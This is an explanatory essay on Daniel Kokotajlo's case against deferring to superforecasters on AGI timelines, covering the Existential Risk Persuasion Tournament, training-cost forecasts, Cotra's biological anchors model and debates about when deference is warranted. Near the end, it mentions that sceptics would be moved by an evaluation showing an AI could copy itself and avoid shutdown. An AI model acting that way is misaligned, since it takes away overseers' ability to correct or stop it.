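# Daniel Kokotajlo's case against deferring to superforecasters on AI timelines

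## What did the superforecasters predict about AGI, and why would anyone defer to them?

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers are known within a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a group of them when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would arrive. Their median answers put it decades away. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected it within a few years, and argued in public comments that the superforecasters' AI forecasts were badly wrong and deserved little weight.

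An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a given level of AI arrives. It depends on guesses about hardware, algorithms and spending that most readers can't check. A civil servant, or a student choosing a career, will probably defer to somebody, which means moving their estimate towards another person's because of who that person is, regardless of the arguments. Superforecasters looked like good candidates because their past forecasts had been scored for accuracy.

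### Earning the title

The name "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. In the early 2010s, the project competed in a tournament funded by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Volunteers put probabilities on short-run questions. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, gives examples such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether a certain country would see protests.

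The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for such forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes most. After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams.

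A forecaster can have one good year by luck. A participant in the project writes in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes about 100 separate questions to tell skill from lucky guessing, and that the project needed nine months to build up such a record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe a growing body of research in which accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. This persistence matters more for deference than any single score, because nobody would have reason to consult last year's winners if they fell back to average this year.

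The most famous claim for superforecasters is that they beat US intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The claim has some support, since the agencies ran their own secret forecasting platform alongside the public tournament and the Good Judgment Project came out well ahead. But the comparison was between the project's best formula for pooling many people's forecasts and an internal prediction market, where analysts traded on outcomes, and critics think the pooling explains much of the gap. Karger's summary to Rodriguez and Harris is milder: ordinary people's forecasts were "as accurate or maybe more accurate than experts in some domains."

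That is still a better credential than most pundits have, but it applies to short-range questions. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written with FRI, Hadshar (2023) grants that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI or to forecasts decades ahead.

### How the tournament worked

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses the numbers, which must be a slip, because one of Hadshar's own tables lists 88 superforecasters who answered a question about AI risk. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons, biology and AI. A "domain expert" on an AI question is a participant FRI chose for knowledge of AI.

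Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage FRI merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total, and FRI paid bonuses for rationales that persuaded others. Everyone answered the core questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also got a random selection of 45 other questions and could volunteer for more, which is why some of the AI questions drew so few answers.

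In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers report that participants' attempts to persuade one another changed few minds, even among the most active. Comments under the announcement suggest some reasons. One participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk from AI unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert figures don't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

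### Paying for forecasts nobody can check yet

A prize awarded in 2022 can't depend on whether a forecast about 2100 came true. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way round this in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median. Forecasters win bigger prizes for a smaller squared distance between their prediction and that median. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question properly and answer honestly, their best prediction of that group's median is their own best guess at the truth.

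In one example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of these answers is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. But if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, then the two easier answers lose the prize and only 500 million is stable.

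This also assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same number. That assumption is optimistic for pandemic deaths, and it was even less plausible for AGI in 2022, because thoughtful people who had read the same arguments had timelines that differed by decades.

The method has experimental support. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, and the two groups were equally accurate. Both beat a control group with no accuracy incentive. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness that matters for AI, which is that a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. They propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the missing fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9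 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. This works when the fact can be found by searching, as with an untranslated newspaper article, but it would not have helped someone who had seen an unreleased language model in the summer of 2022, because the other team could not have found that information however hard they searched.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. As Hadshar describes it, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they were scored on how well they predicted the two groups. A participant might have privately thought AGI by 2050 was 70% likely but guessed that the superforecasters' median would be 20% and the experts' 45%. The actual medians on one of the AGI questions were 20.5% and 45.5%, so this participant would have scored almost perfectly regardless of the 70%.

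Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting the two groups' forecasts, but in Hadshar's breakdown, their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their better score adds little reason to trust them.

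### The AGI forecasts

Two tournament questions dealt with AGI or something near it. One asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100, which leaves the definition to one man's judgement. The other asked when the first single AI system meeting four tests would be trained, tested and publicly known:

- it reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human;
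- it answers questions competently across diverse fields;
- it does well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark;
- it learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

After the tournament FRI also sent participants a survey, which asked about AGI by 2070 under a third definition. The medians, as Hadshar reports them:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
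|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| *people answering* | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| Four-part "advanced AI", median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| *people answering* | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| *people answering* | 78 | 59 | 23 |

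The 1% for 2030 is the boldest number here and the first that anyone can check. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later follow-up from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes it among the forecasts due in 2030. The 9% beside it is much less reliable than it looks, because it is the median of only five answers and so is just the third-highest of them.

The superforecasters' estimates also converged during the tournament. On the Bostrom question, the standard deviation of their estimates fell by 42%, while that of the domain experts' estimates roughly tripled. The superforecasters may have converged because they pooled good evidence or because they talked each other into a shared view, and we can't determine which from these figures alone.

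The teams' written rationales partly explain the late dates. Forecasters with longer timelines doubted that the scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve with more computation and data, would hold all the way to AGI, and they expected that a fundamental breakthrough would be needed first. They were also wary after some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI. A few of their teammates extrapolated from the language models of the previous year or two and had medians within a decade. One team wrote that its majority "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI." Another thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had spent years on the question, and named Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long 2020 report on AI timelines and whose median by then was 2040, earlier than the team's own.

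Not everyone with a forecasting record agreed with the superforecasters. On the day the XPT closed, the community medians on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were 2028 for an easier AGI question and 2040 for a harder one. Hadshar judges the XPT's four-part test to fall between the two in difficulty, but the superforecasters' date of 2060 is later than both. A few months later, in January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that by 2030 an AI would exist that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts.

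### How much the wording mattered

The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. It defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI transforms the world about as profoundly. The superforecasters' median was 13% by 2070. A straight line between their Bostrom figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a little over 40% for 2070, so changing the question cut the probability by about two thirds. ChatGPT's release on 30 November, during the survey, should if anything have raised their forecasts.

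Part of the superforecasters' drop on AGI might come from who answered, since 78 took the survey and only about 30 had answered the Bostrom question. Both the tournament and the survey included a question on whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, which allows a rough check. Superforecasters gave nearly the same probability in the tournament (2.75%, 34 people) as in the survey (3%, 78 people), which suggests that the wording was the main cause of their drop on AGI. The AI experts' estimate on the same question fell from 25% in the tournament (five people) to 5% in the survey (23 people). That swing is a reason for caution when comparing the experts' 9% with the superforecasters' 1%.

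The survey answers are also somewhat inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, nearly the same deadline. Their median probability for growth above 15% was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The survey offered no accuracy prizes and no discussion, so some carelessness is unsurprising. Still, a reader who wants to defer has to choose between answers as different as "2060" and "probably well after 2070."

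### Kokotajlo's position

Kokotajlo had done a different kind of forecasting. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for how AI would develop from 2022 to 2026. He worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and called for more transparency from the top AI companies when he left. He now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. In its *About Us*, the nonprofit judges that the 2021 scenario "held up well", though this is his own organisation's assessment.

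In 2023, Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 for AI that could do nearly all the jobs people do entirely remotely. The superforecasters' median for the four-part system, which looks easier to achieve, was 33 years later. The survey's definition is closer to his, and the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of meeting it by 2070, which implies a median more than 40 years after his.

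## What did Kokotajlo say the tournament got wrong?

Kokotajlo objected in short comments in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as kokotajlod. He argued that the superforecasters were badly wrong about how much developers would pay to train their largest models. He also argued that the tournament left out the most important question for AI timelines, which is how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI.

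### A $100 million training run in 2030

A training run is the computation that produces one AI model, and its cost indicates how much money a developer will risk on scale. XPT participants forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median was $35 million for 2024 and about $100 million for 2030. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison written with FRI, Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling every 8.4 years, which puts the 2050 figure at about $300 million.

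In *Language models surprised us* (2023), which she drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper, Ajeya Cotra noted that both superforecasters and experts put the 2030 run at roughly $100–180 million, but she predicted that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. Kokotajlo commented on the piece that the 2030 forecast "still boggles my mind" and asked whether anyone could explain it. Under a post by Hadshar, he called the forecasters "so in the dark about compute spending" that he just pretended they had given more reasonable numbers.

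He also asked there whether they had any idea how much GPT-4 cost in 2022. They couldn't have known, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, and *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* notes that it was unclear how much OpenAI was spending on it when forecasting closed in October 2022. Epoch, a research group that tracks computing in AI, later produced estimates of $50 million and $60 million. So a model trained in 2022 had already passed the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. Their forecast was wrong, but few people outside OpenAI, where Kokotajlo worked, had this evidence at the time.

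A commenter called erickb made much the same defence, saying that the forecasts dated from before ChatGPT, Microsoft's big investment in OpenAI and any serious information about GPT-4, and were "low, but not ridiculous." Kokotajlo called this fair but pointed to evidence that anyone could have known about at the time. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of which he attributed to computing, and people widely took GPT-3's success in 2020 as proof that scaling was a good idea.

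This is a better argument than the one about GPT-4, though the public record was less one-sided than he made it sound. GPT-3's training had cost only about $4.6 million, so reaching $35 million by the end of 2024 meant doubling about every year and a half, which is not stagnation. The forecast is odd because the superforecasters expected growth to slow sharply at about the first date they were asked about. After 2024, their forecasts have spending doubling about every four years until it reaches $100 million six years later, and then every twelve or thirteen years until it reaches $300 million in 2050. Their forecasts imply spending growth of 6.4% to 11% a year over the period to 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, while Epoch's range, extrapolated from past runs, was 34% to 91%.

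### The mistake in his numbers

Kokotajlo's original comment misstated the most aggressive forecast. He wrote that it was a $70 million run in 2025, with a doubling time of more than six years after that, reaching only $140 million in 2032. It was actually $250 million in 2030. Kokotajlo added a correction and an apology after Josh Rosenberg, who managed the comparison for FRI, pointed out the error.

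He had misread the table's cost "to" 2025 as the cost "in" 2025, when the forecast was for the end of 2024. He had also taken the table's doubling time to be the forecasters' own, but Hadshar had calculated it by drawing a smooth curve between their 2024 and 2050 answers, ignoring 2030. The forecasters expected faster growth before 2030 than after it, so the curve runs well below their actual 2030 forecast. At a doubling every 6.7 years, $70 million grows to about $130 million by 2030, roughly half of what they forecast.

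Kokotajlo also misread "most aggressive" in Hadshar's table as meaning the boldest forecaster, an error his correction doesn't mention. Each forecaster gave a range of percentiles, including a 95th, the cost they thought the largest run had only a 5% chance of exceeding. The "most aggressive" figure is the median of those 95th percentiles. Some individuals went higher, and one team's summary mentions a member whose numbers for the distant future were "astronomical" because they allowed for an economic explosion driven by AI. So Kokotajlo was wrong to say that even the boldest forecasters expected so little. The figure still reflects badly on the superforecasters, since a typical one gave about a 5% chance that any run in 2030 would cost more than $250 million.

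Kokotajlo concluded that his frustration was "still basically correct, if a bit overblown". That assessment is about right for the spending forecast, with one exception.

He had also calculated that the aggressive forecast came to about a quarter of the computing Microsoft had paid for from 2019. With the corrected figure, it comes to half. The comparison also sets one training run against a budget that had to cover several years of work. Cotra's report estimates that a large project costs two to ten times as much as the computation for its final run, so a $1 billion project might include a final run of $100–500 million. A weaker version of Kokotajlo's point still holds, since the superforecasters' median for 2030 was a run that a single investment made in 2019 could have paid for.

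### Why the forecasters expected so little growth

In the team rationales that Hadshar quotes, forecasters who gave low estimates mostly started from what the biggest runs cost at the time and applied a modest multiplier. Those who gave high estimates followed Cotra and asked what a technology company or a government could afford.

The forecasters who gave low estimates had a reasonable argument from recent history. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. One team calculated that on this trend the largest run of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost less than $5 million. Another team thought costs had been "stuck" at around $10 million for several years. Extrapolating the trend to 2030 looked naive if it had already failed.

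They had other reasons too:

- Meta and Google were cutting costs, and the days of easy money seemed to be over.
- Cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of already trained models would offset the growth in model size.
- DeepMind's Chinchilla results suggested that very large language models would run short of training data, and one team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla.
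- Companies might have been spending for status, and might soon come to their senses.
- Developers might build systems out of many small parts, so that total spending rose while each run stayed cheap.

The point about cost-cutting was reasonable in 2022. Cotra herself had become a little less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025 because technology shares had fallen. The Chinchilla argument was weaker, because that research was about how to divide a given amount of computation between a bigger model and more data. It implied lower spending only if developers could not find more data. A trend that has fallen behind an extreme forecast may also still be growing quickly. Hadshar cites a later analysis in which the doubling time was about six months.

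Some forecasters may also have misread the question. It counted unreleased models, but the teams hardly took this into account in their summaries. Cotra expected the most expensive training run at any time to be for an unreleased model, costing perhaps two to eight times as much as the largest public one. Applying that multiple would have raised the superforecasters' 2024 figure to between $70 million and $280 million.

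Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, answered Kokotajlo's request for an explanation by looking up how the forecasts had changed during the tournament. The experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose by a smaller amount. Finnveden thought the experts' numbers were already too low before the discussion and much worse after it. Kokotajlo took the experts' shift as evidence of groupthink.

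### How Cotra's model turns spending into a date

Training costs matter for AI timelines partly because of Cotra's biological anchors model, published in 2020. It estimates when somebody will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody knows, so Cotra used a probability distribution, the compute requirements distribution. She based it on biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, or all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Her estimates for the different anchors run from about 10^28 to 10^41 operations. GPT-3 took about 10^23.
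2. Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how many operations a dollar will buy in each future year.
4. Estimate how many dollars a developer will spend on one run in that year, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.
5. Multiply the dollars by the operations per dollar to get the computation a developer can afford. The probability for that year is the share of the distribution, after the reduction for better algorithms, that falls below this amount.

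The XPT asked about steps 2, 3 and 4, though not in quite the same terms. Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into the model and left Cotra's distribution as it was:

| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10–70 million |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7–11.2 years |
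| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6–7.5 years |
| Computation required halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5–3.4 years |
| *Chance it is affordable by 2030* | 8% | 3% | 1–6% |
| *by 2050* | 46% | 20% | 7–32% |
| *by 2100* | 78% | 60% | 31–71% |

The median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. The effect is so large because slow growth compounds. The computation a developer can afford grows about 65,000-fold between 2025 and 2045 with Cotra's figures for spending and prices, but only about 150-fold with the superforecasters' figures. Spending growth is the largest source of the difference.

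But the superforecasters did not get their own timelines from this model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median in the survey after the tournament was 3.75%. Correcting their spending forecasts would therefore not lead them to agree with Kokotajlo. The spending error is better evidence about how well they understood the AI industry than about any particular step in their reasoning about AGI.

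### The input the tournament left out

The XPT did not ask about the compute requirements distribution, which Kokotajlo considers the most subjective input and the one with the most influence on the answer. He called the comparison a "nice exercise", practice for the real task of thinking about that distribution. He wrote that if you keep Cotra's other inputs and replace her distribution with one he finds reasonable, the median comes out around 2030. A more extreme distribution than hers could push the date back as far as you like.

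Hadshar agreed that the distribution mattered more than the other inputs, but replied that those inputs were negligible only for someone with Kokotajlo's view of the distribution. For anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, the XPT's figures delay the median by four decades.

Finnveden then pointed out that the XPT's inputs would delay Kokotajlo's timeline as well. Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed mainly about the distribution because they roughly agreed about everything else, including rapid growth in spending, but the XPT forecasters expected almost no such growth. A rough calculation supports Finnveden's point. Cotra's inputs imply a $4 billion run in 2030, forty times the superforecasters' median. Closing that gap at the superforecasters' own rates of progress after 2030 would take about five and a half years, moving a 2030 median to the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo responded to this problem with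 his remark about pretending they had given more reasonable numbers. His two objections therefore depend on each other, because he can dismiss the XPT's inputs as unimportant only if he has already rejected its spending forecasts. Finnveden added that forecasters who shared Kokotajlo's view of the requirements would probably have predicted higher spending too.

Kokotajlo gave little support in the thread for his alternative distribution. When a reader asked for a write-up of the beliefs behind the 2030 median, he said he had none, and offered a short document from 2021 and some posts on narrower points. Moving the median from about 2050 to 2030 while keeping Cotra's other inputs would require lowering the typical computing requirement by a factor in the millions. He later said, from memory, that he had reached 2030 by adjusting every input in Cotra's spreadsheet, which would make the change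 to the distribution smaller than his 2023 comment suggests. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* observes critically that his main improvement to the model was to throw out the biological anchors and use his own estimate of the computation required.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander instead blames the estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and which turned out to be about 200%. He argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because using only the most plausible one, which is in the middle of the range, barely changes the result. Putting measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives AGI in 2030.

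Alexander's test doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because it left the middle of the distribution where it was, and Kokotajlo wanted to move it. But his distribution is hard to combine with faster algorithmic progress. With both his distribution and algorithmic progress of 200% a year, Cotra's model would have put the median at around 2025, which is mild evidence that his distribution was too low. Kokotajlo had been ahead of Cotra on algorithms. When he reviewed Hadshar's comparison, he pointed to a 2022 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu in which the computation needed for a given result halved every nine months, compared with every 13 to 16 months in Cotra's sources.

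The superforecasters did better than Cotra here too, with a halving time of 1.6 years, although their question was only about image classification. Hadshar expected them to be closer than Cotra on this input but further off on spending and hardware prices. Hadshar's own guess for the largest training run by 2025 was $650 million, below Cotra's figure and far above the superforecasters'. Hadshar was inclined to "basically ignore" the XPT on how spending would grow after that. With these adjustments, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's 46%. Hadshar declined to adopt that as a personal timeline, because it still relied on a distribution of compute requirements that Hadshar had not examined.

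## Does a good record on other questions carry over to AI?

Kokotajlo's complaint about training costs concerns a single forecast. Setting aside the superforecasters' AGI dates as well takes a more general argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. You should defer to people on a subject only if you have evidence that they are good at that subject.
2. Superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects.
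3. Where anyone can check their AI forecasts, those forecasts look poor.
4. So their AGI dates deserve little weight.

In his comments on the tournament, Kokotajlo argued that the spending forecast was poor and suspected superforecasters of copying each other, but he didn't lay the argument out like this. The rule about when to defer comes from Thomas Larsen, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, who concluded in 2026 that superforecasters' views on AI should have basically no effect on your own. Hardly anyone disputes that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions other than AI. Hadshar even lists "out-of-distribution events", meaning events unlike those in the past record, among the areas where evidence of their skill is limited.

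### Larsen's four reasons to defer

Larsen lists four good reasons for deferring to someone and argues that none of them applies to superforecasters on AI.

Larsen thinks a visibly good track record has to be in exactly the relevant subject, because people who are sound on their own subject often have crazy views about other subjects. He says superforecasters have repeatedly and massively underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. He also mentions a forecasting contest called AI 2025, where the top entrants he recognised all seemed to be specialists in AI risk. This is weak evidence, as he more or less admits, because he was more likely to recognise people from his own field and didn't know whether any superforecasters had entered. He anticipates the reply that benchmarks exaggerate AI's effect on the world. He doubts superforecasters would have done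 better on something like AI revenue, but he knows of no systematic forecasts that would settle it.

Another reason is that a profession selects strongly for true beliefs. Larsen would believe a mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics without following the proof, because mathematicians who get things wrong are found out. He would trust engineers about cars and historians about plain historical facts, but he is much less inclined to trust philosophers or sociologists, whose claims are harder to check. He thinks superforecasters are selected for true beliefs far less strongly than mathematicians are, and that their poor results on AI outweigh that selection anyway.

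You might also defer to people whose arguments keep changing your mind. Larsen has talked about AI with a few superforecasters and found them smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable. They mainly argued from the outside view, which means forecasting from how often similar things have happened. For example, they would say that new technologies have rarely threatened extinction. Larsen suggests that anyone in AI who wants to defer to superforecasters should first meet one and hear their reasons. As an easier check, a commenter pointed to 17 superforecasters' reviews of a well-known report on AI risk, which Good Judgment has published.

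Finally, you could defer to someone because they are honest and much smarter than you. Larsen thinks being a superforecaster is no better a reason to defer on these grounds than a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

Kokotajlo's rule about track records seems too strict. Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections, gold prices and protests. Few of them can have been experts in all three, so their record is already evidence that their skill carries over between subjects. The remaining question is whether it extends to AI.

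### From geopolitics to chess

Eli Lifland, another of Kokotajlo's colleagues, thinks that whether superforecasters or experts do better depends more on how specialised and complex a question is than on whether it is short-range and has a clear answer, as people often say. Choosing the best move in a chess game is a short-range forecasting problem, but nobody would ask a superforecaster instead of a chess player. A grantmaker deciding whether to fund an organisation is also forecasting, and Lifland expects most people to agree that the grantmaker would do this much better than a superforecaster. He places questions on a spectrum from geopolitics to chess and says it is very unclear where long-range AI forecasts belong.

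This claim is weaker than Larsen's and, I think, more defensible. It can also be tested on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. Superforecasters should do well on these if only the time range matters, but experts should beat them if specialisation matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but those questions covered much more than AI.

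Lifland also thinks people overrate the superforecaster title. He guesses that very roughly 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff could earn it if they put in the time. He is a strong general forecaster himself. On INFER, a forecasting platform, he and two colleagues from Samotsvety took three of the top four places, and no superforecaster did better. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while Lifland put it at 55%. Superforecasters also gave only a 14% chance that Covid cases in the Delta wave would pass a level that they later passed.

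Two misses prove little, because events with a probability of around 15% should happen about one time in seven. One commenter argued that an elite group's mistakes are easy to find afterwards, and that a fair test would fix the questions in advance. But Lifland's results undermine one argument for late AGI dates, that people who are good at forecasting in general tend to expect them. Samotsvety's members are such forecasters, and they expected AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did.

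### Do superforecasters copy each other?

Kokotajlo doubted that the thirty or so superforecasters who answered the tournament's AGI questions had reached their agreement independently. If they hadn't, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Posting as kokotajlod, he wrote that the superforecasters he had talked to seemed much more prone to groupthink than he had expected, "as if they were deferring to each other a lot." He thought this made perfect sense, because superforecasters perform well, and someone who enters forecasting tournaments would gradually learn to defer to them by reflex.

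When forecasters copy one another, each person's score can improve even as the group becomes less informative. Suppose thirty forecasters are equally accurate on average. If their errors are independent, averaging their forecasts cuts the expected squared error to a thirtieth. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, averaging cuts it only to about half, as much as averaging two independent forecasts would. In an ordinary tournament, forecasters can discover a shared mistake when the answers arrive within months, but a forecast for 2060 gets no comparable check.

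The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that prompted Kokotajlo's comment doesn't fit it well. He was responding to Finnveden's figures on training costs, in which mainly the experts changed their forecasts. The superforecasters' forecast was already low when participants were still working alone, so groupthink during the tournament can't explain it. The superforecasters might have brought a shared way of thinking from earlier tournaments, which is closer to what Kokotajlo describes, but his evidence for that is his own conversations.

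Hadshar suggests the opposite, that superforecasters "may be less subject to biases like groupthink" than experts, but doesn't offer evidence either. The superforecasters' AGI estimates converged during the tournament, which slightly supports Kokotajlo's view, though sharing good evidence could have had the same effect. The clearest admission of copying came from a participant chosen as a biology expert, not as a superforecaster, who later wrote that on the AI questions they had just gone with what everyone else was predicting.

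### How much did the participants know about AI?

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, has a simpler explanation for the late dates. He says most participants knew little about AI. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, even among the experts, whom the organisers had apparently chosen for a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal reasoning, and they came to think the problem might be solvable.

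McCluskey partly blamed the format. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought discussion was mostly unproductive after the first couple of weeks. Discussion was spread over 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He wondered whether most changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind."

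McCluskey is one participant, and he already thought the others underestimated AI. Another participant had the opposite complaint, that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't addressed serious criticism of their views. Both participants found the discussion shallow. If that was why the superforecasters were so sceptical, a longer and better discussion should have made them less sceptical.

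In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project. The 22 participants were eleven sceptics about AI risk (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven domain experts who were worried about it. They read background material, talked on video calls and looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

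| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics barely changed their views, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they didn't know the arguments or didn't try hard enough. One reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

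A bigger problem is that FRI had picked the sceptics for being sceptical. As one participant pointed out, failing to persuade people selected for disagreeing with you is very different from failing to persuade a random group of superforecasters. Another commenter, himself a superforecaster, replied that the original tournament hadn't selected for scepticism and the superforecasters hadn't changed their views there either. That is a fair answer, but McCluskey's account gives a possible reason why they didn't.

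The project is only indirect evidence about AI timelines. It was mainly about catastrophe, and the two groups agreed almost exactly on whether very capable AI would arrive by 2100, a deadline too distant to separate Kokotajlo's date from the superforecasters'. People can also fully understand the arguments about AI risk and still know little about how fast the technology is improving, which was the more important gap in knowledge in 2022.

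The project makes it hard to dismiss the sceptics as uninformed. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. They said they would respond to demonstrations, such as an outside evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason neither side changed its views in the original tournament: people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. That would apply to the experts as much as to the superforecasters.

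### What Larsen's critics got right

A commenter who defended deferring to superforecasters called part of Larsen's argument circular, because Larsen has his own views about what good reasoning on AI looks like and counts it against superforecasters that they disagree with those views.

Larsen agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss the superforecasters' views, but denied that this was circular. He argued that one proper reason to defer to people is that their arguments seem right to you. The superforecasters' arguments didn't seem right to him, and he had addressed the other reasons separately. He accepted the use of base rates but thought the superforecasters were using the wrong one, because AI is more like the arrival of a new species than like an ordinary technology. The adversarial collaboration supports this description of the dispute, since the worried participants started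 from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

His answer works for Larsen, who knows enough about AI to judge the arguments, but it doesn't help the civil servant who was thinking of deferring because they can't judge them. If Larsen tells the civil servant that superforecasters argue badly, he is asking the civil servant to defer to him instead. An outsider can check only one of his four reasons, the track record, without first taking a side.

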